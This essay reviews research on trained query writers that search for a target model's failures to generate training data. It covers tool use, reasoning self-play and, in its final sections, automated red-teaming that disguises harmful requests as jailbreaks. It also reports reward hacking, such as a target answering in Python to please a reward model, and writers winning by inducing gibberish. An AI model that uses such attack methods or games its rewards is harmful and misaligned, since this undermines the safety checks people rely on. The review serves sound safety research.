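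Guo and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of a two-point lead is due to chance. Scores in the table move by as much as 11 points between rounds. The trained writer's data did better in five of the six final comparisons, if the 0.6B results with LoRA and full fine-tuning are included. If the two sources were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this favourable to the trained writer would occur about 11% of the time. In the text, Guo and colleagues also mistakenly attribute the gains of 2.61 and 6.05 points to "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct", but in the results table they belong to the 3B model.

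### How much comes from aiming at failures?

Training might improve a writer's data simply because the writer gets better at writing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained their argument-mining writer against a model trained to pick out the real annotated text from among synthetic ones. The writer's reward depends on realism, not on what the final argument-mining model gets wrong. Averaged over three F1 scores and five runs, one such model scored 71.58 on AAEC after training on the human data alone, 73.35 with the best mixture of data written by GPT-4o, and 75.89 with the trained writer's data. Data from a writer with only supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 70.50. A better score from a trained writer therefore doesn't show that targeting the model's failures helped. Showing that requires a comparison with a similar writer that wasn't trained to target them.

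In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, an early study of a system called ReverseGen, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned a proposer to write queries relevant to a task. They then ran the target on these queries and paired those it failed with those it handled well. They used the pairs to train the proposer to favour queries that the target failed, through direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They repeated this with the target frozen, then fine-tuned the target once on the resulting queries. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the target on queries the proposer wrote before it had learned to cause failures.

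Training the proposer to find failures helped most in safety. Vicuna-7B's attack success rate (the share of test prompts that drew a harmful reply), averaged over three test sets, fell from 10.94% to 2.17% with the ordinary proposer's queries and to 0.66% with the failure-trained proposer's. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on relevant queries of any kind. In school mathematics, training the proposer to find failures raised the score by 0.31 points on GSM-Plus, an adversarial version of the GSM8k benchmark, and lowered it by 0.51 points on GSM8k. Differences that small may well be noise.

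Jagatap, Anand and colleagues (2025), at Amazon, found a steadier benefit in *Reinforcement Learning for Adversarial Query Generation to Enhance Relevance*. Their target is a small classifier that judges how relevant a shopper's search is to a product or category. It has few real searches to learn from when products are new. The writer receives a product and a relevance label, writes a search to match, and gets a higher reward when the classifier's prediction disagrees with the label. The writer could cheat by writing "washing machine" when asked for a search relevant to a medicine, because the classifier would rightly call this irrelevant and still be marked wrong. To discourage this, they started with a writer fine-tuned on real searches and penalised it for drifting from that starting point. They ran four cycles, retraining the classifier and then the writer in each.

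The score used here is the area under the classifier's precision–recall curve, which is higher when the classifier separates the categories better. On three public data sets, the fine-tuned writer's searches raised this score by 0.52, 0.08 and 1.58 points, and adversarial training added another 0.42, 1.03 and 1.84. On Amazon's own pharmacy data, the relative gains over the original classifier were 0.30% with a prompted writer, 2.38% with a fine-tuned one and 3.26% with adversarial training. In a live test, the new classifier raised purchases in one category by 3.8%. The paper reports no live test of the version with only a fine-tuned writer, so adversarial training may account for just a small part of that increase. The paper also leaves open whether the method helps where real searches are plentiful.

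Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) make a more general case against static data in *ATGEN*, which trains a model to write tests that expose bugs in programs. They argue that a fixed collection of buggy programs imposes a "fixed-difficulty ceiling", because a model that can catch all those bugs has nothing harder to learn from. Whenever their model exposes a bug, they therefore sample new solutions to the same problem from GPT-4o-mini, looking for one that is still wrong but passes the model's test. This adversary is not trained. They did not ask it for deliberate bugs, because these might teach the model to recognise artificial mistakes instead of real ones. The same worry applies to a trained query writer, whose requests may drift away from anything a user would type.

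The results support the argument only modestly. *ATGEN* measures the share of tests that are correct and also make the buggy program fail. An earlier 7B model, fine-tuned on static examples, scored 16.24%. Reinforcement learning on static programs raised the score to 34.02%, and adding the adversary raised it to 36.99%. So the adversary accounts for about 3 of the 21 points gained, and the change of training method for most of the rest. The adversary also helped less on the hardest third of the programs (2.6 points) than on the easiest (3.3 points), the opposite of what we would expect if the ceiling were the main obstacle.

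*ATGEN* shows that untrained sampling gains little beyond 20 attempts. Raising the limit from 10 attempts to 20 increased the share of suitable harder programs from 17.1% to 23.0%, but raising it to 30 increased the share only to 23.7%. A trained adversary might do better at that point, although *ATGEN* doesn't test one.

### Would more data or a larger writer do as well?

A model can write far more queries than people can, and this advantage is easy to confuse with better targeting. Li, Gao and colleagues report that ReverseGen improved calibration by 8.84% over human data. (A well-calibrated model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.) But that figure compares 10,000 synthetic questions, which scored 0.763, with 2,448 human questions, which scored 0.701. With 2,448 questions each, the scores were 0.703 and 0.701, and the target trained on synthetic questions was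 less accurate (44.91% against 48.15%). When the query writer wasn't trained on the target's failures, 10,000 of its questions scored 0.729, so the larger untargeted set helped calibration more than the smaller targeted one.

The evidence that *Tool-R0* outperforms larger existing data sets is weaker than its reported average suggests. Acikgoz and colleagues report an average of 47.84% over five tool-use benchmarks for a 1.5B model trained in their loop. The same model averaged between 43.60% and 46.06% after training on four curated data sets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples, and 41.65% when the generator stayed untrained. But the five scores they list for *Tool-R0* average 47.29%, so its lead over the best curated set is 1.2 points. That lead comes entirely from one benchmark, SealTool. On the other four, *Tool-R0* averages 38.4%, behind two of the curated sets. Acikgoz and colleagues also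 used supervised fine-tuning for the curated data and reinforcement learning for their own. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the choice between these methods alone changed the 0.6B model's final accuracy by nine points on either set of rewordings.

Evidence conflicts on whether a larger writer helps more than adversarial or reinforcement training of a smaller one. On one of Jagatap and colleagues' public data sets, a larger writer with fine-tuning alone raised the classifier's score by 4.89%, compared with about 0.5% from adversarial training of the smaller writer. In coding, *Ask to Distill* (2026) reports the opposite. It trains a question writer for one student model, which then learns from a stronger teacher. Across three benchmarks, a student-sized writer trained with reinforcement learning outperformed both the student and the teacher used as untrained writers. On one benchmark, the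 student reached roughly 35%, above the teacher's own 33.7%.

Access to the target's failures may matter more than the writer's size. In geometry, *Socratic-Geo* (2026) gave a 3B writer the solver's failure logs and the code behind the problems. The solver reached 48.47%, ahead of every baseline trained on 10,000 examples. *LoopTool* likewise got useful requests from an untrained writer by showing it what had gone wrong. A developer could try showing the target's failures to an untrained writer before training one.

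None of these comparisons gives both sides the same total computation. Guo and colleagues match the number of rewordings but not the additional computation used to train the writer. *Ask to Distill* holds the student's training fixed but leaves out the writer's. *CompassPlay* (2026) counts GPU-hours and, in theorem proving, matches its baseline with 40% fewer, but that baseline is another trained writer. No study from 2026 appears to have compared a trained writer with static data at equal compute. *GenEnv* (2025) nevertheless recommends moving "beyond larger static datasets" towards simulators that adapt to the model. A fair test of that advice would let the static side use as much computation as the writer's training took to sample more queries and keep only the valid failures.

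## Should the query writer want the target to fail every time?

In a strictly zero-sum game, the query writer gets the highest reward from queries that the target never answers correctly. Let $p$ be the target's *pass rate* on a query, the share of its sampled answers that are correct. With the +1 and −1 rewards that Guo and colleagues use, the writer's average reward for a valid query is $1-2p$. This ranks queries in the same order as the simpler $1-p$, and both are highest at $p=0$.

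A query that the target fails every time may still be one it could learn to answer, such as a question about packing a coat that always makes the weather assistant open the calendar. Other queries with a pass rate of zero are impossible, or so hard that the target can't learn to answer them. A validity gate may catch an impossible request, but a clear, well-formed problem that is far too hard will get through. Many systems therefore reward the writer for queries that the target solves some of the time. Whether that is better than rewarding queries it always fails depends largely on how the target learns from its failures.

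### Eight answers to one query

Suppose the target answers each query eight times and gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table compares three rewards for the writer: the zero-sum reward $1-p$, the intermediate-difficulty reward $1-2|p-\tfrac12|$, and the variance of the target's own rewards, $p(1-p)$. The last two columns give the advantages GRPO would assign to the target's answers.

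| Correct answers | Pass rate | Zero-sum reward | Intermediate-difficulty reward | Variance | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.109 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

A zero-sum query writer gets the highest reward when all eight of the target's answers are wrong, but the target learns nothing from such a query because every advantage is zero.

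Switching to PPO doesn't help. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains language models on synthetic zero-sum games, gives the general reason. If every available action leads to the same return, the expected gradient is zero for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action. PPO's reward predictor is such a baseline, so a bad prediction only adds noise to the update.

Between the two extremes, the exact pass rate $p$ affects training less than it affects the intermediate-difficulty reward. GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so a single success in eight tries gets a large advantage. Measured by the total size of its advantages, a query solved once in eight has about two-thirds of the effect of one solved four times, but it earns only a quarter of the intermediate-difficulty reward.

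Eight answers are also too few to distinguish a query the target always fails from one it usually fails. If the target's true pass rate is 1/8, all eight answers will be wrong about 34% of the time. An intermediate-difficulty reward then gives the writer nothing for a query the target could have learned from.

### Training on a known answer

Supervised fine-tuning escapes this objection because the target doesn't have to produce the correct answer before it can learn from it. Suppose only one answer $\hat{y}$ counts as correct, so that $p=\pi_T(\hat{y}\mid x)$. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the expected reward, $\nabla p$. Supervised fine-tuning follows $\nabla\log p$, and the two are related by

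$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p.$$

The supervised and reinforcement-learning gradients point in the same direction, but at $p=0.01$ the reinforcement-learning gradient is a hundred times smaller. For a one-token answer, the gradient with respect to the correct token's raw score is $1-p$ in supervised training, which equals the zero-sum reward, and $p(1-p)$ in reinforcement learning, which equals the variance. In this simple case, the zero-sum reward therefore favors queries that produce the largest gradients under supervised training, while a variance reward favors those that produce the largest gradients under reinforcement learning.

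Guo and colleagues can train this way because every seed comes with a correct call. But their experiments don't show much benefit from it, since full fine-tuning was their least stable method and reinforcement learning gave their best results. Reinforcement learning could still work there because their writer succeeds as soon as the target gives one wrong answer, so many of its successful rewordings presumably had pass rates well above zero.

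The escape also depends on the label being correct. Supervised training changes the target most when the target assigns the lowest probability to the labelled answer, which is often when the target is right and the label is wrong.

### When a solvable query is still hopeless

A correct label doesn't guarantee that a query is worth learning from. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) describes a game in which every valid query has a solution, but the writer can still halt learning.

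The writer receives a short Python program and produces a variant that behaves differently on at least one input, along with one such input as proof. The target sees both programs and must find any input on which they differ. Running the programs verifies both inputs, so the game needs no judge model. In the paper's example, the original program returns 0 for any Fibonacci index of zero or below, while the variant checks only for zero. The writer offers −1 as proof, because the variant then calls itself until it hits a limit, and the target wins by answering −2.

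If the writer produces only valid variants, one player wins whenever the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. Miceli Barone and colleagues prove that no program can take every pair of programs that behave differently and find an input on which they differ. They present this as an advantage because the writer can, in principle, always find something harder. But it also means that a zero-sum writer never runs out of queries the target can't answer.

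One such query is a cryptographic puzzle. The writer picks a secret phrase, computes its SHA-3-256 hash (a fixed-length value that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse), and stores the hash in the variant. The variant returns "Bananas" if the input has that hash and otherwise behaves like the original. The writer knows a valid answer because it chose the phrase first, but the target would have to search for longer than the age of the universe to find one. In this system the target trains only on the answers it gets right, so a writer that discovered this trick would stop the target from learning. Supervised training on the secret phrase would give the target a gradient, but would only teach it to memorise that phrase.

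As a remedy, Miceli Barone and colleagues propose asking the writer for a specific difficulty level, defined as ten times the share of the target's attempts that fail. They then measure the level the writer actually reached and put that number into its training example, so the writer gradually learns what each level means. Level 7, for example, comes to mean programs that the current target solves 30% of the time. Both players can do well at once, so the game becomes positive-sum and the writer acts more like a teacher.

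Their own experiments nevertheless asked for level 10 throughout. Their budget was too limited to train the writer until it seriously challenged the target. After seven rounds of training the writer, the untrained target (GPT-4o mini) still solved 76% of its variants, which is a difficulty of about 2.4. At that stage, asking for the maximum pushes the writer toward harder variants. They recommend lowering the level if the target starts to fall behind. The writer also couldn't run code, which it would need to compute the hash.

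The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the danger of a zero-sum reward, because the writer was never strong enough to cause it. They also provide only mixed evidence of a benefit. One round of training raised the target's success to 87% on the same kind of variant. On a difficult test that swaps the names of two Python functions, GPT-4o mini improved from 1.65% to 5.35%, but GPT-4.1 nano fell from 2.80% to 2.50%. The paper does not compare its variants with ones from a non-adversarial source.

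### Rewarding both models for a good exchange

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tested a zero-sum version and a modified version of the same system. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both writes and answers the queries, with a special prompt for writing them. It writes several queries and answers each one several times, and a separate reward model scores the answers. In the zero-sum version, called LSP-Zero, the writer's reward for query $x$ is $-V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the average score of the answers to $x$.

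Scores from a reward model vary continuously, so eight bad answers to an impossible request rarely get the same score, and the target still gets a gradient. It learns which bad answer the reward model scores highest. In some early runs, the target began answering most queries in Python because the reward model used at the time scored such answers highly, even when they clearly didn't help the user.

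A KL penalty keeps the writer's queries meaningful. Kuba and colleagues describe its role as pivotal, but both versions include it, so the experiments don't show how much it contributes. The penalty also does nothing to prevent impossible requests in fluent English. After 1,000 training steps, one request was for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, another was for a new programming language, with its compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The target replied that the submarine would be very difficult, if not impossible, to build, but offered a design anyway. It also stated that the pressure at 100 metres is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the true figure is about 11.

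The modified version, LSP, adds a quality reward. A frozen copy of the original model gives each exchange up to seven points for things like a clear instruction and a reply that addresses the core of the question. Both players receive these points, which average $V_Q(x)$, so the writer's reward becomes $-V(x)+V_Q(x)$ and the target's average reward becomes $V(x)+V_Q(x)$. These rewards add up to $2V_Q(x)$ instead of zero, so both players gain from a sensible exchange even though they still compete over the original score.

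Kuba and colleagues measured how often each trained model's replies beat the original model's on AlpacaEval, a set of user instructions, with GPT-4o as judge. Ties count separately, so the original model would score about 33% against itself.

| Starting point | Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing data set (Alpaca) | LSP-Zero | LSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.9% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
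| Model already trained on that data | 40.9% (no further training) | 40.0% | 43.1% |

When training starts from the original model, LSP and its zero-sum version, LSP-Zero, do about equally well, and both nearly match training on the existing data. LSP-Zero falls behind only when training starts from the stronger model, where it loses 0.9 points and LSP gains 2.2. This fits the idea that a zero-sum reward does little harm early on, when the query writer can still find ordinary weaknesses, but it is a single comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain also seems to come from the open-ended conversation part of the test, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% with LSP and to 36.3% with LSP-Zero.

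### Aiming for the middle

Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which one model writes and solves its own coding tasks, changes the zero-sum reward very little. As *CompassPlay* describes it, the writer earns $1-p$ unless the target gets every attempt right or every attempt wrong. This looks like an invitation to write tasks that the target solves once, but a writer that aims so low often ends up with no successes at all. With eight attempts, its expected reward is

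$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8,$$

where $p$ is now the true pass rate. The maximum is at about 26%, or roughly two successes in eight. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) shows more generally that rewards of the form $s^a(1-s)^b$, where $s$ is the measured pass rate, have a single best true pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) aims for a target that fails half the time. Its writer and target start as copies of the same model and use no human questions or answers. *R-Zero* therefore has no correct answers to compare with, so it samples ten answers to each question from the target and treats the most common one as the label. The writer's reward is $1-2|\hat{p}-\tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for repetition, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the label. The target then trains only on questions where three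 to seven of the ten answers match.

They justify this target with a bound on how far the current model is from an optimal one, which they give as at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$. This is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. But if the optimal model is the one that maximises reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the current model, the distance has an exact formula:

$$\log\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)-\frac{p}{\beta}.$$

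It peaks at a pass rate of 42% when $\beta=1$ and at about 10% when $\beta=0.1$. The variance is a good approximation when $\beta$ is large, but it isn't a bound in general, and the peak is well below one half when the penalty is weak.

The method works for a while. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.58% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 44.36% after training on questions from an untrained writer, and 48.06% after one round with a trained writer. Two more rounds raised the average to 49.07%.

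The weakness is that the labels come from a majority vote, and agreement is a poor guide to truth on hard questions. Taking GPT-4o's answers as correct, *R-Zero* finds that the labels were right for 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. With Gemini as the reference, the figures were 71%, 56% and 49%. A question with two plausible readings can also split the vote evenly and earn the writer the full reward. Discarding questions with little agreement removes some of the bad ones. Without that filter, the average on general reasoning tests fell from 30.41% to 24.26%, though the mathematics average fell by less than a point.

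*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes its answers from documents instead. The writer sees a web page and asks a question whose answer is on it, and the target has to answer without seeing the page. The writer's reward is highest when the variance of the target's pass/fail results is 0.25, which again means a pass rate of one half. The paper also compares four writer rewards within this system. The average score was 40.7% with Absolute Zero's reward, 41.4% with a simple pass-rate threshold, 43.6% with *R-Zero*'s reward and 44.9% with *SPICE*'s own. This favours rewarding questions of medium difficulty over the hardest ones, but the comparison leaves out the plain zero-sum reward.

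*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found the reverse. It replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a pass rate of one half, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The paper suggests the gains in *R-Zero* come from other parts of the system. The best pass rate probably depends on the task, the training method and how reliable the labels are, so a developer can't simply copy the number from another system.

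A more basic problem is that a pass rate of one half shows only that the target can sometimes answer a query, not that the query is useful. Suppose the writer asks, "I've chosen heads or tails; which is it?" and records an answer. The target will be right about half the time, and the writer will earn the highest possible reward for a question that teaches nothing except the recorded answer. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* argues that a sufficiently clever writer has several such strategies, each of which stops the target from learning anything useful. It recommends tying the queries closely to real material and limiting self-play.

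### Measuring usefulness more directly

*CompassPlay* tries to distinguish between queries with the same pass rate. For coding tasks that the target solves some but not all of the time, the writer's reward is the cosine of the angle between two directions: the one in which training on the task would move the target's parameters, and the one in which training on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions would move them. Over three runs, the target averaged 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics with this reward, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with Absolute Zero's reward. It scored 55.0% and 48.0% in a single run that trained only the solving role. So Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty helped with coding but apparently not with mathematics, where results varied considerably between runs.

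Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, do without a pass rate altogether, because advice and creative writing have no single correct answer. Their writer produces a query $x$ together with a hint $h$. The target answers without the hint, and the system then checks how much less probable that answer becomes once the hint is added. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the writer's reward is

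$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})\big],$$

minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. On an easy query, a hint adds little to what the target would say anyway. On a hopeless one, a useless hint shouldn't change much either. A large $\delta$ is therefore meant to show that the query is hard and that the hint supplies something the target lacks. The target then learns, through direct preference optimisation, to prefer its answer with the hint to its answer without it.

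However, $\delta$ measures change, not improvement. A hint to answer in French would make an English answer very improbable without making the new answer better. *G-Zero* trains the target only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, partly because high values may come from hints that give the solution away. One round of training on that half raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average from 33.95% to 34.96%. Training on the upper half, which the writer's reward favours most, raised it only to 34.04%.

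After two rounds with *G-Zero*, Qwen's average reached 35.43%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rose from 42.77% to 43.90%. With *R-Zero*, both models ended below their starting averages, Qwen at 32.59% and Llama at 40.89%. Four of the seven scores in these averages come from versions of one instruction-following test, which puts *R-Zero* at a disadvantage because it trains only on mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen scored 14.92% with *R-Zero* and 11.15% with *G-Zero*.

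Pass rates also take a long time to measure. In software engineering, one attempt can take tens of minutes, and the writer needs several attempts at every task it proposes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replace most of these attempts with a predictor that takes little compute, in a system called PROPEL. They first run the target on a pool of generated tasks, then train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from a frozen language model's internal activations whether the target will solve a task in one to three of eight attempts. The probe then provides the writer's reward during training, so the target doesn't have to attempt the tasks.

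With a 3-billion-parameter target, the share of coding tasks in the desired range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, and with a 7-billion-parameter target, it rose from 5.3% to 12.6%. For software tasks in code repositories that the writer hadn't trained on, it rose from 9.8% to 19.6%. The probes were only modestly accurate, at 59% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. PROPEL still did better than a writer trained with real attempts by the 3-billion-parameter target, which reached only 14.0% and used about 54,000 attempts, compared with PROPEL's 23,000.

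Part of the improvement comes from writing fewer broken tasks. For the smaller target, the share of valid tasks rose from 67% to 91%. If the figures above are shares of all generated tasks, as they appear to be, the share of valid tasks that fell in the range rose from about 15% to 22%. The writer also became repetitive, with about 74% of its coding tasks involving sorting or ordering, up from 32%. Wolf and colleagues evaluate the writer against a fixed target, so these figures show that it can write tasks of a chosen difficulty, but not that a target improves more by training on them.

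### Where maximum difficulty makes sense

The zero-sum reward has two practical advantages. It doesn't require choosing the right difficulty, whereas Wolf and colleagues had to change their difficulty range from 1–3 successes in 8 attempts to 1–2 in 3 when attempts required more resources. It also needs only one answer per query, since one answer gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of $1-p$. A reward for intermediate difficulty needs more than one, because with a single answer the measured pass rate is always 0 or 1 and the reward is always zero.

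More importantly, an intermediate-difficulty reward ignores the target's most reliable failures. If the assistant opens the calendar every time someone asks about a coat, that question has a pass rate of zero, so the writer gets no reward for it. A developer would want to know about this failure and already has the correct call to train on. The same applies to a chatbot that gives a harmful answer whenever a request takes a certain unusual form. Such requests may be too rare to affect average performance, but an attacker needs only one that works. A zero-sum writer will look for them, although in safety games it may also learn to win by getting the target to produce nonsense.

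Maximum difficulty is also a natural aim when the target isn't supposed to learn. In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) train a writer to produce hard optimisation problems, such as deciding which warehouses to open, for testing conventional solver software. The solver stays fixed and reports how many branches it had to search, so the writer can learn from degrees of difficulty instead of a simple pass or fail. The writer gets no reward for a problem unless it has a feasible solution and a finite optimum. For warehouse problems, the median number of branches rose by a factor of 1.7 to 5.0 with their larger model. But even here, the reward for branches stops increasing at 5,000, and another term keeps the writer from simply making the problems bigger.

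A training loop can also reward the writer for difficulty and choose the target's training data by a different rule. *J-Zero* (2026) bases the writer's reward on one minus the judge's average score for the target's answers, adjusted for repetition and bad formatting. It then uses the spread of those scores to select tasks informative enough to train on. When correct answers are known, a developer could use supervised training for the queries the target always fails and reinforcement learning for those it sometimes solves. This would keep the coat question in the data, but it would also keep the hash puzzle unless someone checked whether a solver without the secret phrase had a realistic chance of solving it.

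## How well does the method harden models against attacks?

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so a low attack success rate means little on its own. A useful test also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, which researchers call *over-refusal*. They test for it with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on Linux.

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced GPO, the forerunner of the systems described here, in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*. They used separate language models for the target and the writer, and alternated between training the target for 200 steps and the writer for 400. The target's reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that its reply was safe. The writer was rewarded for lowering that probability, with a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones.

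After supervised fine-tuning alone, the target gave unsafe replies to 30.2% of 2,000 harmful prompts that Anthropic had collected. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts cut this to 10.9%, compared with 9.3% for a trained writer without the bonus and 4.5% for one with it. The methods ranked the same on two other test sets. Training the writer therefore helped little without the bonus, which rewards varied prompts. The main results measure only safety, so they don't show whether the target also began to refuse harmless requests.

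The bonus also helped the writer, but only when the writer trained against a target that was learning too. Zheng and colleagues tested their writers on three other models. The bonus raised the attack success rate from 45.1% to 48.6% for a writer trained in the game, but lowered it from 37.7% to 33.6% for one trained against a fixed target. They suggest that the fixed target was too easy to attack for the writer to learn prompts that were both varied and effective.

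### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model as both writer and target and builds a defence against over-refusal into the game. Half of its 26,000 seed queries are harmful, and the other half are harmless but imitate the harmful ones in form. For example, a request for a program that deletes government files is paired with a request for one that reads public government files.

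The query writer rewrites half of the harmful seeds and half of the harmless ones. It makes the harmful requests harder to recognise and makes the harmless ones look suspicious while keeping them innocent. The target receives the remaining seeds unchanged. Half the queries are harmless, so the target loses points on them if it always refuses. It could win that way if every query were harmful.

Both roles reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning. A judge model, WildGuard, then labels whether the query was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The target's score is as follows, where $h$ is the size of the harm reward and $f$ is the size of the refusal reward.

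| Judge's label for the query | Target gives a safe answer | Target refuses | Target gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $h-f$ | $h+f$ | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless | $h+f$ | $h-f$ | $-h+f$ |

The writer receives the opposite score. It scores highest when the target complies with a harmful request, and it scores higher when the target refuses a harmless request than when the target answers it.

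Two further rewards are not part of the zero-sum game. Each role gains points for laying out its reasoning in the required format and loses points otherwise. The writer also gains points if the judge gives the rewritten query the same label as the seed, and loses points if not. This second reward stops the writer from turning harmless seeds into harmful queries. But it also penalises the writer for disguising a harmful request so well that the judge labels it harmless, and a developer would particularly want to find such disguises.

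### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the target replies safely to every prompt. Their proof uses a simpler reward $r(x,y)$, which is −1 for an unsafe reply, at least 0 for a safe one, and exactly 0 for a bare refusal. Let $\pi_W^*$ and $\pi_T^*$ be the equilibrium strategies and $V$ the target's expected reward when both players use them.

1. A target that refuses everything earns 0 against any writer. At equilibrium the target can't gain by switching to that policy, so $V\ge 0$.
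2. The writer can't gain by switching either, even to sending a single prompt $x_0$ every time. The target's expected reward on any prompt is therefore at least $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T^*(\cdot\mid x_0)}\big[r(x_0,y)\big]\;\ge\;V\;\ge\;0.$$

3. A prompt that always drew an unsafe reply would give the target −1. No such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

The second step covers prompts that the writer never sends at equilibrium, which is why the result applies to every possible attack.

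This settles the matter for a target that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. A language model samples its replies, and the proof then limits only the average. Suppose the best safe reply to $x_0$ earns $m$, and the target replies unsafely with probability $q$. Its expected reward is at most $-q+(1-q)m$, so

$$q\le\frac{m-V}{1+m}.$$

If refusing is the best possible reply, then $m=0$ and $q$ must be 0. But if a helpful, safe reply would earn 1 and the value of the game is 0, the target could reply unsafely half the time and still be in equilibrium.

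The theorem's guarantee also depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model scores a harmful reply as safe, training rewards neither the query writer for eliciting it nor the target for avoiding it, so the target may still give that reply at equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the game is at equilibrium.

The rewards used in training weaken the guarantee further. According to the table, a target that refuses everything may earn only $h-f$, while a harmful answer to a query labelled harmless earns $f-h$. $h$ must be larger than $f$ for the argument to rule out a prompt that always draws such an answer. If the two are equal, refusing and answering harmfully both earn zero on a disguised request that the judge has mislabelled as harmless.

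In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the format and faithfulness rewards as approximate constraints on what each player may do, and conclude that the theorem applies "verbatim" to the constrained game. But the first step of the proof relies on a target that refuses everything, and one of their example constraints forbids the target from refusing harmless queries. The proof therefore needs a different fallback policy. A target that answered every query with something harmless but irrelevant would work, since the judge would not label this a refusal. This also shows that the game's rewards have little to do with whether the target is useful.

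### How much did the moving opponent add?

Liu and colleagues observed this loss of usefulness when they compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-14B. The attack columns below give the percentage of disguised harmful requests that drew a harmful reply. The last column gives the percentage of AlpacaEval instructions on which an automatic judge preferred the model's reply to GPT-4o's, corrected for length.

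| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 95.6 | 36.9 |
| Target only | 51.4 | 8.3 | 96.8 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 97.1 | 21.0 |
| Target only, with chat examples | 50.5 | 8.4 | 96.9 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with chat examples | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.3 | 38.1 |

Self-play alone gave the lowest attack success rates but greatly reduced the model's conversational quality. Liu and colleagues restored that quality by mixing in supervised training on the original model's answers to ordinary requests, which reduced the improvement on WildJailbreak by about ten points. They call this version Self-RedTeam.

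Training only the target achieved 24 of the 37 points that the full system gained on WildJailbreak. The other 13 points can't all be attributed to the writer's *adapting*. The seeds are all plain requests, so the target-only model was apparently never trained on disguised ones, whereas the self-play model was trained on thousands. A target trained on rewrites from a frozen writer would have been a fairer comparison.

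The abstract reports safety improvements of "up to 95%" for models that already had safety training. This matches one result for Llama-3.1-8B, whose attack success rate on plain harmful requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The average relative improvement across the tests was 33% to 45%, depending on the model. Disguised requests remained a serious problem for some models. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama but only from 86.4% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. The same Qwen model's rate fell from 88% to 80% against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that adapts over several conversation turns.

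Over-refusal stayed low. On harmless WildJailbreak requests written to look harmful, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of answering fell from 99.2% to 97.9% and Llama's from 98.4% to 93.6%. LLM-LAT, a rival defence that perturbs a model's internal activations during training, almost eliminated harmful replies, but it also cut Llama's rate of answering harmless XSTest requests from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Training against a target that was also learning produced a better writer, too. When Liu and colleagues trained a writer against a fixed target instead, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on sentence embeddings. The writer trained against a fixed target also became much less faithful to its seeds, so some of its high success rate came from changing the request.

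### When nonsense counts as a win

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to treating safety as a zero-sum game. In AdvGame, their system from Meta (December 2025), the target should answer harmless requests helpfully and respond to harmful ones with a *deflection*, a safe reply on a related subject. In a zero-sum game, the query writer wins whenever the target's reply fails that standard, so it can win by confusing the target into producing gibberish. The target then learns to stay coherent but learns little about recognising harmful requests.

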